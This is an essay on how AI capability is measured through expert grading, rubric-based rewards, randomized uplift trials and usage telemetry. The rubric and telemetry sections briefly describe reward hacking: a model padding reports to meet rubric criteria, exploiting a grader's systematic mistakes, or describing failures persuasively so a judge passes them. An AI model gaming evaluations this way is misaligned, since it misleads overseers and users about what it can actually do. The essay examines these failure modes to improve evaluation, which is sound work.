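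Lu and colleagues argue that a company's standards change with its business, and that a test of production work has to change with them. Changing the test gives some protection against targeting, since a developer can't train for criteria the client hasn't formed yet, but it also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. Many companies have no settled standard at all. In the team's survey of 27 companies that make AI products, 25.9% had no explicit criteria for evaluating them, and 63% had little confidence that a model update had improved their product.

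### Models that had to show judgment

If checkable work is easier to train on, models should be further ahead on it than on work that calls for judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published evidence on this in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, and they write in the rest of the title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure." According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a week of work, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

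The same update included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR staff rated the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR employees considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. But both say that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar," while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar."

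These statements are compatible if a design can be competent enough to clear the bar but still not be worth METR's time to run. Neither account specifies where the bar is, though, so "above the bar" is no reason to think that METR got a usable evaluation from a model.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In September, METR had already used a task that sounds much like this one, a set of conceptual arguments with existing ratings, as one of five test tasks in its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Rating an argument takes judgment, but once people have rated it, a program can measure how close a model comes to their ratings. A developer could therefore train on a collection of rated arguments in much the same way as on math problems.

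METR's results fit the argument for expert grading but do not prove it. Designing an evaluation that specialists would adopt may be harder than a week of programming, whatever developers train on. The set also has few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America from the same coverage, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in one year, so they can at least improve at this kind of work. METR's staff could not tell from the ratings alone whether developers had trained for it or whether skill had carried over from elsewhere.

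METR has been careful about this distinction in its other work. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks." It based this judgment mainly on a contest in training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

### When experts disagree

On GDPval, two experts agreed about 71% of the time. A simple model helps to show how good or bad this is. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that graders must choose one side, and that each grader independently finds the right answer with probability *p*. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

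*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.71,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.82. A single expert would then be wrong on about 18% of comparisons, while the majority of three experts would be right about 92% of the time.

Errors like these pull every score toward 50%, even after OpenAI averages the comparisons. In the simple model, an AI whose work was always worse than the human's would still win 18% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. GPT-4o's win rate of 12.5% is below 18%, which suggests that graders make fewer mistakes when one piece of work is plainly worse than when the two are close. Differences between strong models may therefore look smaller on GDPval than they are.

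OpenAI also asked a second set of experts to review GPT-5's losing deliverables. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better after all. A second look at its wins would presumably have overturned some of them too. The most common verdict on the losing work was that a client could have used it, though the human's was stronger. Experts judged the work bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, and catastrophic in roughly 3%, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. Narrow defeats and dangerous blunders both count as losses in a win rate. For someone deciding whether to rely on a model, the difference between them may matter more than the win rate.

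Experts influence a score before grading starts, because they also choose what the model sees. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured this with records donated by a pharmaceutical company. They rebuilt the company's files, permissions and history, with identifying details removed. Two experts, each with more than ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on events at the company. Each expert also picked the files a model would need for each task, choosing a median of nine from workplaces where an employee could see hundreds.

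Three AI agents met 76.7% of the scoring criteria when they had an expert's selection of files, but 68.0% when they had everything the employee could see. Nearly all of the difference arose because agents found the relevant evidence less often in the full set of files. When they did find it, they did about equally well in both conditions. Replacing one expert's selection with the other's for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average, about a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents. These differences are rough estimates because they come from only eight tasks at one company, but agents still scored higher with an expert's selection whichever task the researchers left out.

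GDPval's experts choose the reference files in the same way, so its scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. When OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. A real client's request is often closer to the short version. Even excellent judges of the finished report may have no way to correct for the help a model got from the brief.

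### Preference for polish

Professionals comparing two documents can prefer the better-looking one even when its substance is worse. On GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, which included following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude scored higher overall, but a client who cared mainly about the numbers might reasonably have preferred GPT-5.

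OpenAI then tested how much GPT-5 could gain from better presentation, without changing the model. It prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for cut-off text, overlapping graphics and similar faults before submitting them. GPT-5 did this in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs were gone, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate with human graders rose by 5 percentage points.

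Most of that gain is real, since black squares make a PDF worse. But the prompt also told GPT-5 to limit its covering message to four sentences and to leave out links to its files because the viewing interface did not support them. The instruction about links fits the model's output to one viewing program without making the model a better accountant or nurse. It is a small example of how a developer can tune for expert grading without seeing any grades in advance.

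Style can also reveal which model wrote something. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not edit the text, and its team noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who favored one model could use these clues to score it higher. Favoritism toward OpenAI does not seem to have decided the result, since a rival's model won.

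### Turning expert judgment back into a training signal

The argument that open-ended work is hard to train on assumes that an expert has to look at every attempt. A developer can avoid this by recording the expert's judgment once, for example in a rubric, and reusing it.

Suppose the financial analyst from the earlier example writes a rubric for the bid comparison. It gives 3 points for using the right exchange rates, 3 for noticing that one bid leaves out delivery, 2 for a clear recommendation and 2 for a one-page summary. A language model reads each report and awards the points. If four attempts score 4, 5, 7 and 8, the average is 6, and training makes the model being trained more likely to write reports like the two above the average and less likely to write reports like the two below it. The rubric may have taken the analyst an hour to write, and the developer can use it to score a million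 reports.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used language models to write a separate rubric for each of thousands of questions in medicine and science, with reference answers as a guide, and then trained a small model on the resulting scores. No physician took part in the training, but the model still got better at meeting criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, a medical test. It also did better on that test than a version trained on a judge's single overall rating of each answer.

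However, a model can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing the job. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the scorer did not intend. If the rubric gives points for noticing the missing delivery cost, a model might learn to mention delivery costs in every report, whether or not a bid leaves them out. A human analyst would soon find this irritating and mark it down, but a language model applying the rubric would keep awarding the points unless somebody rewrote the rubric.

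A developer can also train a model to imitate the graders, as OpenAI did to make GDPval cheaper to run. OpenAI's automated grader reads two deliverables and predicts which one an expert would prefer. It agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while human experts agree with each other 71% of the time. In the simple model above, these rates mean that the automated grader is right about 75% of the time and a human expert about 82%. OpenAI recommends human experts over its grader and doesn't offer automated results for every task.

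The quarter it gets wrong is a bigger problem when a developer uses such a grader for training. Human experts with different backgrounds make partly different mistakes, so a model can't gain much by learning any one expert's quirks. An automated grader tends to repeat the same mistake, and a model trained on its grades will learn to exploit that mistake if doing so raises its score. Language models also recognize and favor their own writing, according to earlier research that Patwardhan and colleagues cite. A weak judge can still be somewhat useful. To improve GPT-5's results, OpenAI had the model produce four versions of each deliverable and let a GPT-5 judge pick the best.

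Automated graders do much better when the criteria are specific. Hua and Lian gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rubric tied to particular pieces of evidence, and experts who rechecked 240 of its decisions agreed with 93.8%. Corrected for chance agreement, that is 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The same correction would give about 0.32 for OpenAI's grader, again assuming a choice between two sides with even odds. The comparison is loose because Hua and Lian's experts were checking decisions the grader had already made, but the difference is large. GPT-5.6 Sol also showed no obvious favoritism toward its own work, which finished last among the three agents.

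Evaluators can reduce disagreement among graders by breaking an expert's overall impression into precise criteria, which also makes the test cheaper and easier to repeat. Lu and colleagues deliberately used this method to turn what companies wanted into automated evaluations, and they offer it to any organization that wants to build its own. But if a language model can apply a criterion reliably in a test, a developer can use it just as reliably in training. Expert grading is noisy because it is vague, but that vagueness is also much of the reason it is hard to train for.

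Keeping the rubric secret helps less than keeping questions secret, because a developer can hire its own financial analysts and ask them what a good report contains. If both groups are competent, their list will overlap heavily with the evaluator's. The developer can't as easily copy the fresh judgment of an expert who compares two whole reports without a list and can object to something new. A model that had learned to mention delivery costs everywhere would score well on the developer's rubric but lose to the human's report when such an expert compared the two.

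## The case for controlled trials of people working with AI

An uplift trial compares what people get done with AI to what a control group gets done without it, whereas secret task sets and expert grading score what a model produces. The argument for this design is that a model can't raise the result by knowing test answers. A model that has memorized HumanEval will get a perfect score on it, but that memorization won't help a programmer repair her company's billing system any faster. If the developer trains the model until she does finish faster, the model has become more useful to her.

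A trial also measures the time people spend working with the model, which a benchmark leaves out. The programmer has to explain the problem to the model, wait for an answer, work out whether it is right and fix it if it isn't.

The control arm measures how long the work takes without AI, which researchers would otherwise have to guess. Epoch AI had no such measurement when it estimated from usage data how much effort AI saves software engineers, so it relied on language models to judge how long the work would have taken. It describes its results as suggestive but not causal evidence.

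### The same work with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the effect of AI on working time as

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

If tasks take 60 minutes on average with AI allowed and 80 minutes without it, *S* is −25%. A positive *S* means that AI makes the work slower. Researchers can't measure both times for the same task, because a developer who has fixed a bug can't fix it again as if for the first time. They therefore decide at random whether to allow AI on each task. Over many tasks, both groups get about the same mix of easy and hard ones, so a difference too large to be chance comes from allowing developers to use AI.

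It matters that the researchers choose the tasks before randomizing. Some earlier experiments instead counted lines of code or finished updates, which can rise without more work getting done, for example when AI writes longer code or people split one update into two.

Researchers can also randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for every task or for none. The result then depends more on who is assigned to which group. If 16 developers take part and the three fastest are all assigned to use AI, AI will look more helpful than it is. When every developer does some tasks with AI and some without, both sets of tasks include work by fast and slow developers, and the trial needs fewer people to detect the same effect.

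But randomizing tasks works only if one task has little influence on the next. A novice who learns a laboratory technique with AI's help would still have that skill when doing the control tasks without AI. People can also teach one another what they have learned. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends choosing the unit of randomization according to how the effect can spread. If classmates share answers, for instance, researchers should randomize whole classes.

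### METR's 2025 trial

Between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial that randomized tasks. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, split into tasks of up to about two hours, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and typically recorded their screens.

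The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the 19% figure corrects for the AI-allowed tasks being slightly harder by chance, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference that AI made. They could not observe that difference directly because they never did the same task both with and without AI.

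Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from its help. The models did worse in large, complicated projects and lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. Finally, the models were unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. Cheating is an unlikely explanation because the researchers found only three instances in 54 screen recordings.

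This result applies to experts working on code they know well, and Becker and colleagues warn against extending it to other settings. Earlier trials on simpler work had found large gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a basic web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, and those with the AI assistant GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that models' training data probably included a lot of similar code. A trial therefore protects against memorized answers only when the work is new. If researchers set a familiar exercise, the model can reproduce a memorized solution, and the researchers will count the benefit as uplift.

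### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and the same method of randomizing tasks. Its 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before, submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories, the stores that hold a project's code. METR (2026) reports these changes in working time when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
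|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI had stopped slowing developers down and had perhaps begun to help, though both of the newer intervals include zero. METR believes the real speed-up was probably larger but considers its data very weak evidence of how much larger. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable."

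The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial because of this. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

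Working time had also become hard to measure because developers could start an agent on one task and do something else while it ran. A developer who supervised three agents on three tasks for an hour and logged an hour for each would record three hours of work for one hour of actual time.

An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take 2 hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, while the other four take 5 hours each by hand and 1 hour with AI. AI cuts her working time on all ten from 32 hours to 15.4, or by 52%. But she keeps the four longer tasks out of the trial because she would hate to do them by hand, so the trial measures a cut of only 5%. A year later, better models cut three of the remaining six tasks to half an hour each, and she keeps those out too. AI now saves her 65% of her time on the ten tasks, but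 the trial still measures 5%.

The trial in this example became less informative because people adopted AI, not because anyone trained a model on its tasks. Targeting tends to raise a benchmark score above a model's ability, whereas adoption makes a trial like METR's underestimate the true effect, and the error grows as AI becomes more useful. The developers missing from the trial are also likely to be the most active users of AI, whom METR would most like to study.

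Widespread use of AI can weaken a control arm even when people agree to be in it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that participants may see AI output in search results, use a chatbot after hours or learn from someone in the other group. METR's first trial let the control arm use search engines, some of which use AI. Exposure like this makes the two groups more alike and usually shrinks the measured effect.

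In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much METR's second trial had missed. TFD calculated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% for the others. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD presents this figure as a rough exercise, not a correction, because the data contain nothing about the missing tasks. Shortening a task from 20 hours to 2 would be a 90% cut, far larger than any in TFD's calculation.

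### METR's attempts to replace the design

METR proposed six ways forward, two of which would still have developers work on their own projects and include a control arm. METR could run shorter experiments and pay more, so that developers would be willing to work without AI for a while. The cost might keep rising, though, because METR (2026) expects the extra effort of working without AI to grow. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks. This would give them less reason to hold back particular tasks, but people unwilling to give up AI altogether would be even less likely to join.

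The other proposals were questionnaires, records of real use, automated tests of AI agents, and experiments in which everyone does the same task. METR has since published results from several of these.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median answers implied that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question, and tripled their speed. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI than without it. The respondents and the developers were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who know about that trial, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR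 could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

AI can speed people up by more than it increases the value they produce, because it changes which tasks they choose. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code updates. Each document or update takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time an update takes. She still divides her day equally, so she now finishes four documents and eight updates. Her old day's work would take 6 hours with AI instead of 8, a speed-up of 33%. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between these two figures. If value equals the square root of the product of documents and updates, the gain is 41%.

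The range widens quickly when AI helps more. If an update used to take five hours and now takes one, the speed-up is 67% on the old mix of tasks and 200% on the new one, and the gain in value is 124%. "The same work with and without AI" can then reasonably mean more than one thing. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials were somewhere between the old mix and the new, which makes the results harder to interpret. The problem also affects estimates from usage records. In an analysis of transcripts from coding agents, a researcher at METR (2026) treats the estimated time savings as a soft upper bound on the true uplift, partly because people give agents work they would not otherwise have done.

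Economists can sometimes find a comparison group without asking anyone to give up AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studies 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compares adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. But firms don't choose at random when to adopt, and this comparison group disappears once every firm has the tools.

METR's newest trial still assigns participants at random, but all of them work with AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot METR published in November, participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further). METR gave each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone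 gets AI, people have less reason to refuse to take part in such a trial. They also can't hold back tasks, since METR sets the task.

But the result compares only two models, so it would be 1.8 whether Opus 4.6 doubled a researcher's speed or reduced it. METR could link a series of such comparisons as new models come out, but to learn the total effect of AI it would still need at least one comparison with people working unaided. A fixed task also gives developers a training target, which uplift trials were supposed to avoid. A computer can time a script automatically, so a developer could train a model on thousands of scripts that need speeding up, even if METR kept its own script secret.

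### Novices in a biology laboratory

A control arm is easier to keep when participants have no established way of doing the work with AI. This is usually true of biology trials, which test whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest hands-on trial so far, from the research group Active Site. In mid-2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks relevant to biosecurity.

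The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. They blocked AI on the control group's devices and on the network. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI as without it, with an interval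 from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

People in the control group, who worked without AI, were no more likely to give up than those in the AI group. In each group, 64 people attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Only four people in the control group reported using AI tools to help them study. Over the eight weeks, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped, while the AI group came to think it was helping less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

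Trials in which novices work only at a computer can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that, across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the AI models often did better alone than the novices using them. This limits the argument that knowing test answers can't help. A participant in a laboratory still has to do the experiment, but if the outcome is a score on benchmark questions, a participant can copy the model's answer, and the trial then partly measures the model's own benchmark performance.

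AI companies have run their own biology trials. According to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's 2024 trial gave 50 experts and 50 students either the web alone or the web and GPT-4. It found at most a mild uplift, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial had only eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. The same comparison lists a controlled trial of Anthropic's models with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, but without a formal statistical test. The trials differed in their tasks and participants as well as their models, so these numbers do not form a trend.

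*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes another small pilot, recommends replacing statistical tests in uplift studies with detailed descriptions of how AI changes what participants do. A good description can explain why AI helped or failed. It would have to come from close observation, because developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up when comparison with the control arm showed it hadn't.

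### How long a result stays current

Trials take months, and the available models can change before a trial ends. Active Site's participants gained access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end of their trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the model version fixed. Researchers then know what they tested, but participants may finish with an old model. Active Site kept its participants closer to the state of the art, but its result applies to a changing mixture of models.

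Another six months passed between Active Site's last session and publication in February 2026. At the pace METR measured in late 2026, the length of tasks that models can finish more than triples in that time. The Center for Global Development notes that a randomized trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the model may no longer be available.

The findings about people working without AI should last longer. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, argued in a post for METR (2026) that the trial was very informative even though it was a snapshot of mid-2025. It surprised most specialists and forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. It also helped establish how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. That baseline would help policymakers interpret a later trial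 that found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the method as repeatable. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, Righetti recommends running such trials every six months if possible, and argues that the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run them rather than a lack of money. The baseline will also need periodic checks, because future novices may have learned some biology from a chatbot before they join the control arm, and AI may have written some of the web pages they read during the trial.

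## The case for measuring real use

A trial takes months and needs people who are willing to work without AI. Studying deployment telemetry, the records of real use, avoids both problems. The companies that run the systems already collect most of these records, so they can study work that people did last week with the model available at the time.

Usage records also capture what evaluators want to know about more closely than any test does. People ask an agent for whatever they need, often in a vague sentence or two, and nobody chose the requests for being easy to grade. In Hua and Lian's study, an expert picked out the files the agent needed. Ordinary work rarely has such an expert, so usage records include the difficulty of finding the right files without anyone having to design it. The records are also large. A company can sample a million conversations, while METR's first trial had 246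 tasks.

Real use also seems to offer some protection against targeting. Nobody can train a model on next month's requests, because they don't exist yet. A developer can train on last month's requests, which will be similar, but a better result would then mean a more useful model, as in an uplift trial. This holds only if the company can tell completed work from work that merely looks complete.

### From a session to a data point

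Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run slowed down overnight. The agent works for twenty minutes, she corrects it once, and it changes a few lines of code. To use this session as evidence, the company has to include it in its sample, remove private details, estimate how long the job would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded and how much help it had. Language models usually do much of this labeling, and any of these steps can introduce errors.

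Studies of real use seldom have too few conversations to analyze. For the January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, its series of reports on how people use Claude models, Anthropic drew about a million conversations from its Claude.ai website and another million transcripts from its programming interface, which mostly serves businesses, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). With a million conversations, the sampling error in a percentage is only about a tenth of a point. But a random sample of Claude's users, however large, leaves out people who prefer a rival's model or have given up on AI.

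Success rates are less precise for small groups. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's own research staff use coding agents, omits from one chart any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With exactly 50 sessions and a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is still about 14 percentage points either way. A session also may not match a task. If a researcher gives up on one agent and starts again with another, the records may show a failure and a success for a single task.

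To protect privacy, Anthropic works with anonymized transcripts. It has Claude answer the same questions about every conversation in the sample, so that it can publish totals instead of conversations. Outsiders therefore can't check Claude's answers against the conversations. Removing private details can also remove information a judge would need, such as the name of the file where the agent was supposed to find the bug.

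Next, a model estimates how long the work would have taken a person. This depends on the person, since a bug that takes the code's author ten minutes to fix may take a new colleague all day. Random errors in these estimates do not cancel out, because short tasks are usually much more common than long ones. Suppose agents complete 70% of 1,000 short tasks and 20% of 100 tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the model wrongly puts 5% of the short tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band and correctly puts 80% of the long ones there, the band will contain 50 short tasks and 80 long ones. Its recorded success rate will be 39%, almost twice the true figure.

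Judging success is the hardest step, partly because a user who leaves without a word may be satisfied or fed up. OpenAI used an AI agent as the judge for its September report and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. The Rundown AI pointed out that this limits how broadly readers can interpret the results. If 40 of 100 sessions succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate will be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the unclear sessions may well differ from the others.

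In the Economic Index, Claude assesses whether Claude succeeded. Language models tend to favor their own writing, and even an impartial judge can mistake a confident summary for finished work. Suppose an agent completes 30 of 100 tasks, and the judge passes all 30 along with 10 of the 70 failures. The recorded success rate is 40%. If a new version completes no more tasks but describes its failures more persuasively, so that the judge passes 25 of them, the rate rises to 55%.

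Usage records usually end with the session, but a researcher may discover a week later that the agent's fix broke something else. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had "lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside of user sessions" and presented first findings from a user survey launched in April. For the same edition, it also sampled use at a higher rate, enough to track it hour by hour, and labeled what each conversation produced. A survey can cover what happens outside the session, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's first trial did.

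### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

In its September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research work, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the median member of its research staff was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at customer prices. Agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, whereas before June they had run for less total time than humans worked.

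Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention.

Some of the report's best evidence comes from changes in how researchers sought help. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments noticed falling attendance, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. These observations are small and local, but they don't depend on a model's labels, so it is hard to see how a classifier biased toward favorable results could have produced them.

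OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed on November 18 and counted only success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so readers can't treat the new figures as a continuation of September's. It also cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, and the rise may therefore not come from better agents alone.

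The averages cover a wide range of success rates. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Some of the remaining 75% may have succeeded after a person stepped in, so it is a misreading to write that agents "fail 75%" of complex inference coding tasks, as a summary line in Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026) on the report does.

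OpenAI's staff gave a mixed account of the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers complained in interviews about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop." They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people that posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents.

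### When people change what they delegate

The caveat about delegation could matter a great deal, as OpenAI's own figures for the two kinds of task show. Imagine a group of researchers who at first ask agents only to write inference and serving code. Their agents succeed 25% of the time. Later, 39% of the requests are for monitoring training runs, and the overall success rate becomes

0.39 × 79% + 0.61 × 25% ≈ 46%.

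The rate has risen by 21 points, though the agents are no better at either kind of work. That rise is nearly as large as the increase OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

The real change in the mix was surely less extreme, and OpenAI's researchers delegate many other kinds of work, but the direction is plausible. For its September report, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of research work. In January, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, a kind of task that agents later did well.

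Success rates can also hide progress, because people delegate harder work as agents improve. A researcher who always delegates tasks with about an even chance of success will record a success rate near 50% every month, even as the agents get better. Sorting tasks by how long they take a person is meant to reveal this progress, because her even-odds tasks would move from the one-hour band to the four-hour band. This only partly solves the problem, because two tasks that take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. OpenAI's rise from 23% to 46% could therefore overstate or understate the agents' improvement.

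A company can correct for part of this by holding the mix of tasks constant: it would calculate October's success rate for each kind of task, then average those rates using March's proportions. This removes the effect in the example above, but not the effect of researchers learning which monitoring tasks are safe to hand over. A more thorough fix is to save a sample of March's requests, along with the files as they stood at the time, and run October's agents on them. This would give the company something like a secret task set drawn from its own work, with the advantage that nobody wrote the tasks as a test. But the reruns would not include the corrections a researcher makes while an agent works, so they could measure only what agents do alone.

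Success rates for delegated tasks also leave out tasks people never delegate. If researchers delegate 10 of every 100 tasks and agents complete 46% of those, the agents have done about 5% of the work. The Rundown AI reports a broader measure from Anthropic, which estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by how long people would need for them and relies partly on ratings by Claude, so it may have the same timing and judging errors as the other figures. It is a share of the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

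### Busy agents and faster research

Many of the published numbers measure how much people use agents rather than what they get from them. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes. The median had risen by 62% in a month. OpenAI said possible contributors included more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and their harnesses behave. An agent that gets stuck and keeps trying the same fix also adds to the total. The researchers do not pay for the work themselves, so these sums do not show what it is worth to them the way a freelancer's spending might.

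The earlier jump in use is a little more informative. Median use per researcher hovered around $150 a day until late July, then climbed steeply. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, guessed that this was when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, people who had tried both models chose to use agents much more once the new one was available. That would be decent evidence that the new model was better, but not of how much better.

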